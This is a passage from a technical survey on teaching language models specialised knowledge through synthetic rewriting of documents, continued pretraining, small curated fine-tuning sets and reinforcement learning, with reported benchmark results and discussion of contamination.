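| Worked case | A fitter is rebuilding a K40 from 2016. She tightens the six bolts in a star pattern and stops at 35 newton-metres. |

These texts place the pump's name close to the number, state the fact in both directions to guard against the reversal curse, and apply the exception for old pumps, all without adding a fact. But the rewriting model can make mistakes. If it omits the cork gasket or makes up a reason for the lower figure, the error may spread through hundreds of texts that all agree with one another. Developers therefore keep the source passage in the prompt and tell the model to stick to it, which reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

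### How much text, and how much accuracy

Yang, Band and colleagues developed EntiGraph, a method that generates training text about the links between entities in a document. They had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and concepts in each of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote texts about how different combinations of two or three of these relate within each document, producing 455 million tokens in total. The team trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, on these texts for two epochs, with replay data.

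Further training on text generated by EntiGraph raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2% on 4,609 four-choice questions that named the article but did not supply it. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-4, also without the articles, scored 51.3%. A model trained on the original articles did worse than one with no further training. Training on versions of the articles rephrased in three fixed styles helped, but each extra batch added less than EntiGraph's did, and the team stopped rephrasing at 38 million tokens.

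It may seem odd that rewriting adds anything, since the source already contains all the information. Yang, Band and colleagues offer a simple model of what happens. Treat the documents as a network in which two items have a link if some sentence relates them. One passage may link A with B and another B with C, while none links A with C. Training on the documents teaches only the stated links, and a rewritten text about A and C supplies the missing one. After t such texts, the share of all possible links that the model knows is roughly

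p + C × (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ),

where p is the share stated in the source, C is the further share that a reader could work out by following chains of links, μ(k) is the fraction of those links that are of type k, and aₖ is the chance that one more text supplies a given link of that type. Easy links fill in early and hard ones late, which produces a long, slow rise, and the curve fits the measured accuracy well. It also implies a ceiling at p + C. No amount of rewriting can teach a model something that does not follow from the documents.

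A fixed recipe may not suit every document, however. A history might be best studied with a timeline, and a technical standard with practice questions. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model propose ways to study each document and then carry them out, and they used the resulting notes as training text. They generated about 4 billion words for each method they compared and trained Llama 3.1 8B with 10% replay data. They then tested it on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers appear on Wikipedia. Training repeatedly on the original pages scored 16%, paraphrases 26%, and generated questions and answers 48%. Active Reading scored 66% when the model knew what kind of test to expect and 63% when it didn't.

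The researchers found that the better methods did not succeed by covering more of the test answers. On a sample of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers covered the most, yet the model trained on them finished well behind. The text from Active Reading repeated its own phrasing much less, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result. Surprisingly, the 8B model learned slightly more from its own notes than from a 70B model's notes (66% against 62%), so a small organisation may not need a stronger model to do the rewriting.

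In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubt that generating training text from documents needs to be complicated. They wrote seven prompts based on research into how people learn and ran them repeatedly on every document. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, searching questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.3% from memory on questions about 200 short Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading test. After training on 120 million tokens that it had generated from the passages, 4,000 times their length, it scored 91.3%. The untrained model scored 91.4% when it was given the passages.

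| Test | Text generated | Before training | After training on rewrites | Untrained model with the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and short books (Yang, Band and colleagues) | 455 million tokens | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Obscure Wikipedia facts (Lin and colleagues) | 4 billion words | 7.4% | 63–66% | 65.9% |
| Company filings, all questions (Lin and colleagues) | 4 billion words | 6.0% | 25–27% | 44.4% |
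| Short Wikipedia passages (Tang and colleagues) | 120 million tokens | 31.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

(The 60.4% is for a search that fetched the passages. The other figures in the last column are for a model that received the right document.)

In direct comparisons with equal amounts of generated text, the seven prompts beat both EntiGraph and Active Reading, mostly by small margins. On the 265 articles and books, they scored 57.0%, against 56.2% for EntiGraph and 51.8% for Active Reading, and their rewriting model was about 50 times cheaper than EntiGraph's. On 609 news articles, with questions that combine several articles, they scored 86.6%, against 85.4% for EntiGraph and 83.3% for Active Reading. On the SQuAD passages, even plain rephrasing reached 86.9% at the full 120 million tokens. Volume seems to matter a great deal once the text is reasonably varied. SEAL, which trains the rewriting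 model by reinforcement learning, led at small volumes but then stuck at 74% because its texts had become nearly identical.

The size of the gain depends much more on the test than on the training method. SQuAD questions ask for a phrase from a short passage, and training on rewritten passages closes almost all of the gap. The questions about whole articles and books ask what an author thinks or why a character acts, and Llama 3 8B scored only 60.4% on them even when a search had found the right article. GPT-4 with the full text scored 86.1%. Most of the shortfall on that test comes from the small model's weaker reading comprehension, which better recall will not fix. Scores on company filings also varied with the type of question. Active Reading scored 66% on questions that only required finding a figure, but 27% when the test also included calculation and reasoning.

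The method also becomes harder as the collection grows. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia pages to the training set, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply, although the set still covered less than 2% of Wikipedia. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, when asked who won an award in 2010, the model named a winner from another year. The team recovered the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and using general replay data for about half of the training text.

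They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia. The model generated 1 trillion tokens from 6 million articles and trained on them four times, alongside the same amount of general text, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. That is more than Olmo 3's entire pretraining. The resulting model, WikiExpert-8B, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3%. It beat a Llama model with 405 billion weights (17.1%) and came close to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion (24.9%). It gained two to four points on more ordinary trivia. Rewriting can therefore give a small model the factual recall of a much larger one, but for an encyclopaedia it takes as much computing as pretraining. A collection of a few hundred documents is a more realistic target, though Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, has used continued pretraining and rewriting at scale for its own model.

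### Missing background

Missing knowledge can also undermine instruction fine-tuning itself. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ten datasets, then tested them on the same examples rewritten as multiple-choice questions. On average, 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned, which in effect meant that the model got them wrong on all five attempts. The team traced these failures to several causes, including contradictory labels and a training order that let later examples overwrite earlier ones. Sometimes the model lacked the background knowledge that an example required.

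To test that explanation, the researchers picked out facts that the base model could not produce in repeated attempts. For each unknown person or thing they collected about 20 documents from WikiData, Google Search and an OpenAI model. They mixed these with general text, one part to four, continued pretraining on the mixture, and then repeated the original fine-tuning. The paper's main text reports accuracy gains of 9.4% to 14.1% on medical, legal and financial tests without saying whether these are percentage points or relative gains. An appendix compares the approach with longer fine-tuning on four datasets and gives smaller figures:

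| Dataset | Ten epochs of fine-tuning, where the baseline had two | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| Legal | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Technical support | +1.4 | +8.7 |
| Financial | +1.1 | +8.0 |

The main text's 12.5% gain on the medical test would equal 8.3 points if it is a relative gain and the starting accuracy was about 66%, so the two sets of figures may describe the same results. About eight points is the safer figure to quote.

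Continued pretraining gave the model about 20 new documents for every gap, while the extra epochs gave it nothing new, so the comparison shows the value of the documents at least as much as that of the training method. The models were also from 2023, and newer ones would lack less background. Fine-tuning may still be able to make a model fit such examples. Gekhman and colleagues' models fit every unknown fact after 50 epochs, though they made more errors elsewhere. Still, based on Xue and colleagues' results, a team whose model fails on its own training examples will probably gain more from finding background documents to train on than from training for longer.

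### Using a new fact in reasoning

Most of these tests cover facts that a document states outright. A professional more often has to combine facts, and a model that can recall each of them may still fail to do so. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 776 wiki-style documents on subjects that Qwen3-4B knew nothing about. If a document gives a scientist's nationality, her birth year and the year she became director of an institute, a recall question might ask for her nationality and an inference question for her age when she became director. A model trained with the best supervised method answered 54.5% of the recall questions correctly but only 7.1% of the inference questions.

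Reinforcement learning might teach a model to use its facts more flexibly, but it cannot work on a fact that the model gets wrong in every attempt. GRIN, a method from Hou and colleagues, addresses this in three stages. The model first turns each sentence of the documents into questions and answers and fine-tunes on them. Given a whole document, it then writes broader questions that span several sentences, with answers. In the last stage it attempts these questions from memory, and the trainer adds the correct answer to each group of attempts as if the model had produced it.

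Each answer can earn up to 2 points, for correct format, overlap with the right answer and an exact match on the key term. Its value is its own score minus the group's average. Suppose that all eight of the model's attempts are wrong and earn 0.5 for format alone, while the supplied answer earns 2. The average is 0.67, so the supplied answer has a value of +1.33 and each attempt −0.17. The training signal for the supplied answer is

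value × log P(supplied answer),

which pulls the model firmly towards it. Later, when six of the eight attempts are right, the average is 1.67 and the supplied answer's value falls to +0.33. The model is then learning mainly from its own successes.

GRIN correctly answered 31.7% of the inference questions, more than four times as many as the best supervised method. It also answered 21.2% of the questions that asked for several facts at once, compared with 11.4% for the best supervised method. On simple recall the two were about level, with GRIN at 52.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same generated questions scored 9.3% on inference, and reinforcement learning without the supplied answer scored almost zero. On a companion test, in which the documents contradicted what the model had already learned, the other methods still scored well below GRIN after 50 epochs of supervised training. With GRIN,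 the old information resurfaced at least once in five attempts for 24% of the facts, compared with 38–47% for the supervised methods.

Some of the gain may come from the answer format, which has the model recall relevant facts before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that such reasoning helps by itself. GRIN's advantage was also smaller on another model, Llama 3.2 3B, where it scored 38.0% on the companion test's inference questions, compared with 33.8% for the best supervised method. The documents were all encyclopaedic, so the results are little guide to procedures or professional judgement, and the model still lacked about half of the simple facts after training. But the GRIN results are good evidence that a model can store a fact in a form that lets it answer the expected question and little else.

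All these methods write new knowledge into the model's existing weights. In *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, Yue, Su and colleagues (2026) instead train a small add-on for each passage, leave the model frozen, and switch on the relevant add-ons when the model becomes uncertain. On a test that combines several documents, a model with 1 billion weights gave exact answers to 18.0% of the questions using this method, compared with 17.0% using ordinary retrieval and 7.7% using a single LoRA add-on trained on all the passages. A team could replace one passage's add-on without changing the rest, which would be useful for a manual that changes, but the experiments only covered models of up to 1.5 billion weights.

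### Adding the documents from the start

Continued pretraining begins after the general model is finished. In March 2026, researchers at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, argued that this is already late. They use the term "finetuner's fallacy" for the belief that fine-tuning a finished model is the cheapest way to specialise it. They propose mixing the field's text into pretraining as a small fraction of all tokens, repeating it many times, and then fine-tuning on the same text as usual.

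One study tested whether mixing a field's documents into pretraining works better than adding them only afterward. It used models with 1 billion weights and three collections of about 300 million tokens each: chemistry, music in written notation, and mathematical proofs. Pretraining ran for 200 billion tokens, with the specialist text making up between 0.1% and 5% of the total. At 5%, the model saw each document about 33 times. A comparison model was pretrained on general text alone. Both models were then fine-tuned on the specialist text until their predictions on held-out documents from the field stopped improving. Mixing in 1–5% from the start produced the better model in all three fields.

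| Field | Reduction in loss on held-out text | Pretraining tokens the rival needed to match it | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times as many | 23% |
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times as many | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times as many | 133% |

The last column compares the small specialised model with a model three times its size that saw the specialised text only in fine-tuning. The small model outperformed the larger one on proofs. It would cost more to train but less to run, and the company estimates that the savings would exceed the extra training cost after about 1 trillion tokens of use.

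The explanation the team favours is overfitting, which is learning the particular documents at the expense of the general pattern. In fine-tuning the model sees nothing but the special text and begins to overfit after about five passes. In pretraining the same documents are scattered among general text, and the model can see them dozens of times before that happens. The team describes the loss on held-out text after T tokens of pretraining as the sum of two trends,

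loss = A × Tᵇ + C + G × Tᵍ,

where b is negative, so the first term shrinks as the model learns, and g is positive, so the last term grows as it memorises. The best fraction of special text therefore falls as pretraining lengthens. On music, 10% was best for runs of under 30 billion tokens and 2% for those beyond 240 billion. Starting early also left the model with less to learn in fine-tuning, so it lost less of its general ability on the way. Adding 10% or 20% replay data to fine-tuning slowed the overfitting without closing the gap.

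These results have considerable limits. An improvement of 0.8–2.0% in loss is small, although it came with gains of up to six points on a mathematics test and four on a music test. The largest model had 3 billion weights, and 200 billion tokens is about a thirtieth of the amount used to pretrain Olmo 3. The advantage grew with model size within the range tested, but nobody has shown that it holds for models a hundred times larger. The company also has a commercial interest in concluding that data deserves more care before pretraining. The comparison favours that conclusion, because few organisations choose between pretraining a 1-billion-weight model and fine-tuning a 3-billion-weight one when they can fine-tune a far larger open-weight model.

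Small collections fared worse. With 30 million tokens of music or fewer, mixing them in throughout a long pretraining run brought little benefit and sometimes did harm, because the model saw the same pieces too often. Waiting until the last tenth of pretraining and adding the music as 1% of the training mix worked better. This is close to continued pretraining with a very large share of replay data. With 3 million tokens, more than twice the length of Yang, Band and colleagues' 265 articles and books, the model overfitted even with the late start. The team says its approach is compatible with synthetic rewriting, which would be the obvious way to get more training text from so small a collection, but its experiments only repeated the original documents.

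## How far can a small set of well-chosen examples go?

Rewriting can turn a few hundred documents into hundreds of millions of tokens of training text. Other researchers keep the training set small and study how much the choice of examples matters when the model and method are fixed. This question matters to any organisation that depends on its own experts. A hospital, for example, can probably collect a thousand good answers from its consultants but will never collect a million.

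Curating a fine-tuning set involves some or all of these operations:

| Operation | What the team does | What it is meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops examples with broken formatting, missing context or little to teach | The model learns to reproduce whatever the answers contain, junk included |
| Removing duplicates | Deletes exact and near copies | Repeated examples carry extra weight and encourage memorising |
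| Selecting | Keeps examples that the base model finds hard, or that resemble the intended task | Training time goes on things the model can already do |
| Balancing | Evens out subjects and types of task | Common topics crowd out rare ones |
| Checking answers | Compares each answer with a reference solution or an expert's view | The model learns mistakes |

### A thousand answers for a chatbot

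The best-known claim for small sets comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They took a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on 1,000 request-answer pairs, about 750,000 tokens. Of these pairs, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They made the requests as varied as they could and kept the answers in a single helpful style.

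Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new requests with those of other systems. They rated its answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases and of Google's chatbot Bard in 58%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In further tests on a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while training on up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind brought no improvement.

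Zhou and colleagues explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set should be enough, since a style is quick to learn.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the GSM8K copy scored 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the GSM8K copy's on 0.24%. This result is a good reason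 to distrust preference as a measure of skill, and human preference was most of LIMA's evidence. Gudibande and colleagues' experience with crowd workers also suggested that preference is a poor measure of skill.

The team also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Errors of format had mostly gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Errors of reasoning kept falling as the training set grew to thousands. Across mathematics, coding and questions that combine several facts, accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D,

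P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law has to fail at some point, because accuracy cannot pass 100%, but nothing in the measured range looked like LIMA's early plateau.

### Textbooks for a small programmer

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), published a month after LIMA, applied the same idea to pretraining. The team started with 35 billion tokens of public Python code. Much of it, such as settings files, fragments that depend on other files, and undocumented tricks, teaches little about programming. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for educational value to a beginner, and the team trained a simple classifier on those ratings to filter the rest, which left about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 wrote another billion tokens of textbooks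 for pretraining and 180 million tokens of short exercises with solutions for fine-tuning.

The resulting model, phi-1, has only 1.3 billion weights, but it solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a special prompt. The team attributed some of the gain to filtering alone. A still smaller model levelled off at 12.2% after training on about 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code, but reached 17.7% when trained on the filtered code for well under half as many steps. By far the largest jump, from 29% to 51%, came from the exercises, which are quite similar to HumanEval's problems.

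*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), published within months of *Textbooks*, reports that a model the same size as phi-1, trained on a filtered 15% of a web dataset, outperformed an equally large one trained on all of it. Filtering of this kind is now routine in pretraining. For domain knowledge, though, the weaknesses listed in *Textbooks* are more relevant. Phi-1 knew little about specialised programming interfaces or less common packages. Textbook-style data teaches the general skill efficiently but omits obscure details, which are often what a domain knowledge gap consists of.

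### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two groups applied LIMA's approach to competition mathematics. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on long worked solutions in which the solver tries an approach, checks it and backtracks. Their hardest test was the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest with 30 problems.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had a Google reasoning model write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. They then drew 1,000 questions, picking a field at random each time and favouring questions in that field with longer solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They did not require the solutions to be correct, and a grader found that only 53.6% of those in the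 final set were.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a smaller set that took more work to assemble. They started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. They gathered solutions from official sources, human experts and several models, discarded those with wrong answers, and chose the ones with the fullest explanations of the crucial steps and the most frequent checks of the work.

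| Experiment | Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None (base model) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| | 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| | 1,000 selected | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| | All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | None (base model) | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
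| | 817 selected | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% |
| | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% |

The base model's scores differ because the two groups tested it in different ways, so comparisons hold only within each experiment. Muennighoff and colleagues gained a little more by controlling how long the model reasoned. When it was about to stop, their program inserted the word "Wait" instead, and the model often went on to correct a mistake. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%. They later replaced the Google model's solutions with ones from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the 32-billion-weight model from this second version is the main reference for the method.

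A small set of worked solutions can clearly raise a model's mathematics scores by a large amount, but it is much less clear that careful selection causes the gain. With 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the gap between random and selected examples in *s1* amounts to four problems. Training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions with poorly controlled reasoning left the model worse than no training at all.

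In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied one property of the training data at a time, again with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They sorted the AIME problems into tiers by how well existing models did on them. On the medium tier, accuracy rose from about 10% to about 90% once the training set had about 500 long solutions in DeepSeek R1's style. Algebra solutions worked as well as geometry solutions. Shorter solutions and solutions in the style of Google's model did worse. A training set built to resemble the test problems beat a random one by only about one point.

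On the hard tier, the small sets left accuracy at about 25%. It then rose with the logarithm of the number of examples and levelled off at around 65%, with the largest set at about a million. Sun and colleagues explain the slow climb by multiplying probabilities. If a solution needs several steps and step i succeeds with probability sᵢ, the chance of getting the whole problem right is roughly

s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

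In one study, researchers split a hard geometry problem into four steps and gave each to the LIMO model separately. The model succeeded in 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of attempts. Multiplying these rates gives 19%, and the model solved the whole problem in 12.5% of attempts. QwQ, a model of the same size with far more training, succeeded at least 87.5% of the time on every step and solved the whole problem 75% of the time. A thousand examples seem to teach the model how to approach a long solution, but it takes many more to make each step reliable.

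Small sets also make the outcome of training less predictable. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models can recover when their reasoning goes astray. The LIMO model recovered worst of those tested, despite decent scores when it worked alone. To find the cause, the researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on either 600–800 examples or more than 8,000. Checkpoints of the small-data models with similar benchmark scores differed widely in how well they recovered, though they were not always worse than the models trained on more data. A team that trains on a few hundred examples should therefore compare several runs on the kinds of failure it cares about.

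In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat offer a theory of why studies of curation contradict one another. They model a selector that judges the difficulty and correctness of examples imperfectly, and derive the resulting test error. Training on a small selected set gives lower test error than training on the full set under some conditions and higher error under others, with sharp boundaries that depend on the amount and quality of the data.

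### What pretraining has to supply

Ye and colleagues argue that a few examples suffice only when the model has already learned the field in pretraining, and that the examples then act as templates for using that knowledge. They tested this by training Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same architecture and size as the newer one, but its pretraining data in mathematics and code was poorer. After training, it scored 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH, against 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. Even without the extra training, the newer model outscored the fine-tuned older one on both tests.

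This is the most direct test of the explanation in mathematics, and the result supports the explanation. However, the two Qwen models are finished chat models, so they differ in instruction tuning as well as pretraining, and comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives the idea a precise form. Its measure is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches a score δ on a task T, written C(T_δ). If the program may also use a model with weights θ, the shortest length is C(T_δ | θ). The information that the model holds about the task is then the difference,

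I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

A program can contain training examples, a small add-on to the weights or a prompt. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built short programs of all three kinds and used the length of the best one as an upper bound. They tested school mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks a 151-kilobyte program was enough to bring an open model to strong performance.

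That figure is less encouraging for specialists for two reasons. First, it covers only the finished program, not the work of finding it, and Ye and colleagues searched tens of millions of problems to find 817. Second, models straight from pretraining often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while models that had already been through instruction tuning and later training stages needed far less. Both *s1* and *LIMO* started from an instruction-tuned model, so their thousand or so examples built on earlier training with much larger datasets.

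Pretraining covers all three of those tasks thoroughly. Medicine is a harder case, and *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a way of reasoning carries over to a field that depends on facts. The researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights on the same medical reasoning examples. One was the plain Qwen2.5 base model, and the other was a version that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions, mostly in mathematics and code. Averaged over five medical tests, the plain model reached 52.8% and the DeepSeek version 38.1%. The researchers suggest that the earlier training conflicted with the medical material. Skill at long mathematical solutions did not help here, and in four of the five tests accuracy followed the correctness of the model's medical facts more closely than the quality of its reasoning.

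More thinking time may not help either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought before answering and found that longer thinking was not yet effective on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many stored facts, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning, and the benefit may come early. The "Wait" trick suits a contest problem because the model can check its algebra, but it has nothing to check a bolt's torque against if the manual was never in its training data.

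In medicine, a small set can still work nearly as well as a large one. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes SFTProbe, a method for choosing training examples. A model trained on 1,000 medical examples selected this way came within 0.6% of one trained on all of M23k, a medical reasoning set of about 23,000 examples. In mathematics, a model trained on 5,000 selected examples matched an earlier model trained on 89,000, using one fifty-third of the computation. Both comparisons are between small and large sets of the same kind. If the original model lacks medical facts that neither set contains, both trained versions will also lack them, and their scores will still match.

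No study here has tested this directly by repeating *LIMO* in a field that pretraining barely covers. The closest evidence comes from Xue and colleagues, who studied examples that models fail to learn. When the models lacked background knowledge, continued pretraining on background documents helped far more than longer fine-tuning on the same examples. This fits the explanation well. For the underwriter, a thousand of her annotated decisions could work if the model already learned insurance principles in pretraining, but they will probably not work well if her judgement depends on the firm's own claims history.

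### Worked examples or reinforcement learning?

Many researchers hold that fine-tuning on worked solutions leads mostly to memorising, which is one reason to consider reinforcement learning instead. Ye and colleagues dispute this view, which they attribute to Chu and colleagues (2025), among others. They tested their model in Chinese, a language absent from their 817 fine-tuning examples. Its score rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on a Chinese mathematics contest, and from 48.2% to 73.4% on the mathematics of a graduate entrance examination. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain these gains, but they show generalisation only within mathematics, a subject the model already knew in both languages.

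*Knowledge or Reasoning?* includes a comparison of the two methods in medicine and mathematics that looks inside the answers. GPT-4o split each answer into steps. For every step the researchers measured the perplexity of the right final answer, meaning how surprised a separate model would be to see it at that point, and averaged the improvement over t steps:

information gain = (1/t) × Σ (perplexity before step i − perplexity after step i).

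The knowledge index is the share of steps whose medical claim agreed with textbooks. Fine-tuning alone raised it from 49.7 to 63.4, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 60.2. The fine-tuned model stated more correct facts but padded its answers with steps that brought it no closer to a conclusion, and its information gain fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Reinforcement learning raised information gain from 0.39 to 0.42. In mathematics, where facts matter less, reinforcement learning produced the most accurate model.

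The 60.2 is surprising because reinforcement learning supplies a score and no facts, so the model cannot have read anything new in that stage. The researchers' explanation is that training removed wrong and irrelevant claims from the model's reasoning, which raises the share of correct ones. That improves how the model uses its knowledge, which a clinician would value, but it does not fill a gap in that knowledge.

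Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked best for the plain model, raising its average medical accuracy from 52.8% to 60.0%, though its knowledge index barely changed (63.4 to 64.2). For the model with mathematical training, the reinforcement learning stage lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 31.5%. Reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already does, so it needs a sound starting point. Hou and colleagues found the same limit with new facts, where reinforcement learning without a supplied answer scored almost zero.

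Where the starting point is sound, combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also reduces the number of worked examples that experts must provide. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) fine-tuned a model on worked rationales and then applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Cutting the rationales from 10,000 to a random 1,000 lowered the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false answers, by only 1.2 points. Rival methods scored 2.5 to 20.8 points below the full version. The rationales apparently taught the model how to work through the task, and 1,000 were nearly enough for that. Sun and colleagues likewise found that models trained with reinforcement learning, or able to run code, passed the 65% level at which fine-tuning stalled on hard problems.

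### Is the gain knowledge or practice?

Curated examples tend to resemble the test, because the people who choose them know what they want the model to do. This makes contamination more likely. Even a set with no test questions may give the model enough practice at one type of task to raise its score without teaching it anything new about the field.

Muennighoff and colleagues screened their questions by looking for short runs of text shared with the tests, much as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. This method finds copies but misses paraphrases. Gunasekar and colleagues found four 13-word overlaps between phi-1's exercises and HumanEval, all harmless coincidences of phrasing.

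They then used two finer measures. One converts each program into a vector and flags pairs whose vectors lie close together, which catches programs that do similar things with different code. The other compares syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its variable names or comments. With these measures, they found that 71 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises. They deleted the matching exercises and retrained the model.

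| Model | 71 problems with a close match | 93 problems without | All 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 81.7% | 26.9% | 50.6% |
| phi-1, retrained without the matches | 74.6% | 32.3% | 50.6% |
| StarCoder, with a special prompt | 57.7% | 29.0% | 41.5% |

After the team deleted 354,000 of the 879,500 exercises under a looser definition of a match, the retrained model still scored 45.1%, ahead of StarCoder. Gunasekar and colleagues take this as proof that contamination does not explain the result, and they are probably right about outright copying. But phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder comes from problems that resembled its exercises, and the two were about level on the rest. They were also about level on 50 deliberately odd problems written by people who had not seen the exercises, where phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. These results support the claim that phi-1 matches a model twelve times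 its size, which is impressive but more modest than the claim that it beats it.

None of these checks covers the base model's pretraining data, which developers seldom release. The safest test is to use questions written after that data's cutoff date. Ye and colleagues partly relied on this when they built test sets from recent Chinese examinations.

A separate experiment can measure practice effects, as in *LitBench* (Varvarigos, Bui and colleagues, 2026). The LitBench tool gathers a field's research papers and the citations between them and turns them into training tasks, such as completing an abstract, deciding whether one paper cites another, or recommending a paper to cite. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on tasks from a single field. As a control, they trained an identical model on the same amount and kind of material, drawn from random unrelated papers.

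| Test | No further training | Trained on unrelated papers | Trained on the field's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, predicting citations | 16.2% | 48.3% | 51.8% |
| Biology, recommending a paper | 4.4% | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Quantum physics, predicting citations | 22.3% | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| Quantum physics, recommending a paper | 1.6% | 44.4% | 52.0% |
| Robotics, predicting citations | 16.8% | 52.0% | 58.8% |
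| Robotics, recommending a paper | 2.0% | 51.1% | 55.7% |

Varvarigos and colleagues emphasise that the specialised model did best every time, but between 83% and 92% of each gain also appeared in a control model trained on papers from other fields. The base model scored so low that it probably often failed to answer in the required form, which any training on the task would fix. Training on the field's own papers added another two to nine points. The benefit of narrower material was similarly modest. On tasks about artificial intelligence in biology, a model trained on that niche scored three to six points higher than models trained on either parent field.

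These proportions come from one small model and from citation tasks, so they should not carry over unchanged to a test of medical or legal facts. But practice effects can be large on factual tests too. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's official training cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on older questions that contained nothing about the events, it answered 32% correctly. The fine-tuning data could not have taught it the answers, so either the model had already picked up more recent news than its cutoff implies, or it had become better at guessing in the right form. To measure what its own field's examples contributed, a team needs a control like LitBench's, with the same number of similar tasks from another field.

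## How much have medical models gained from specialised training?

Researchers have tested specialised models more in medicine than in any other field, partly because medical exams provide thousands of questions with agreed answers. The best-known comparison, between Google's Med-PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4, does not show how much specialised training adds, because the two were built on different base models.

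### Medical models and their bases

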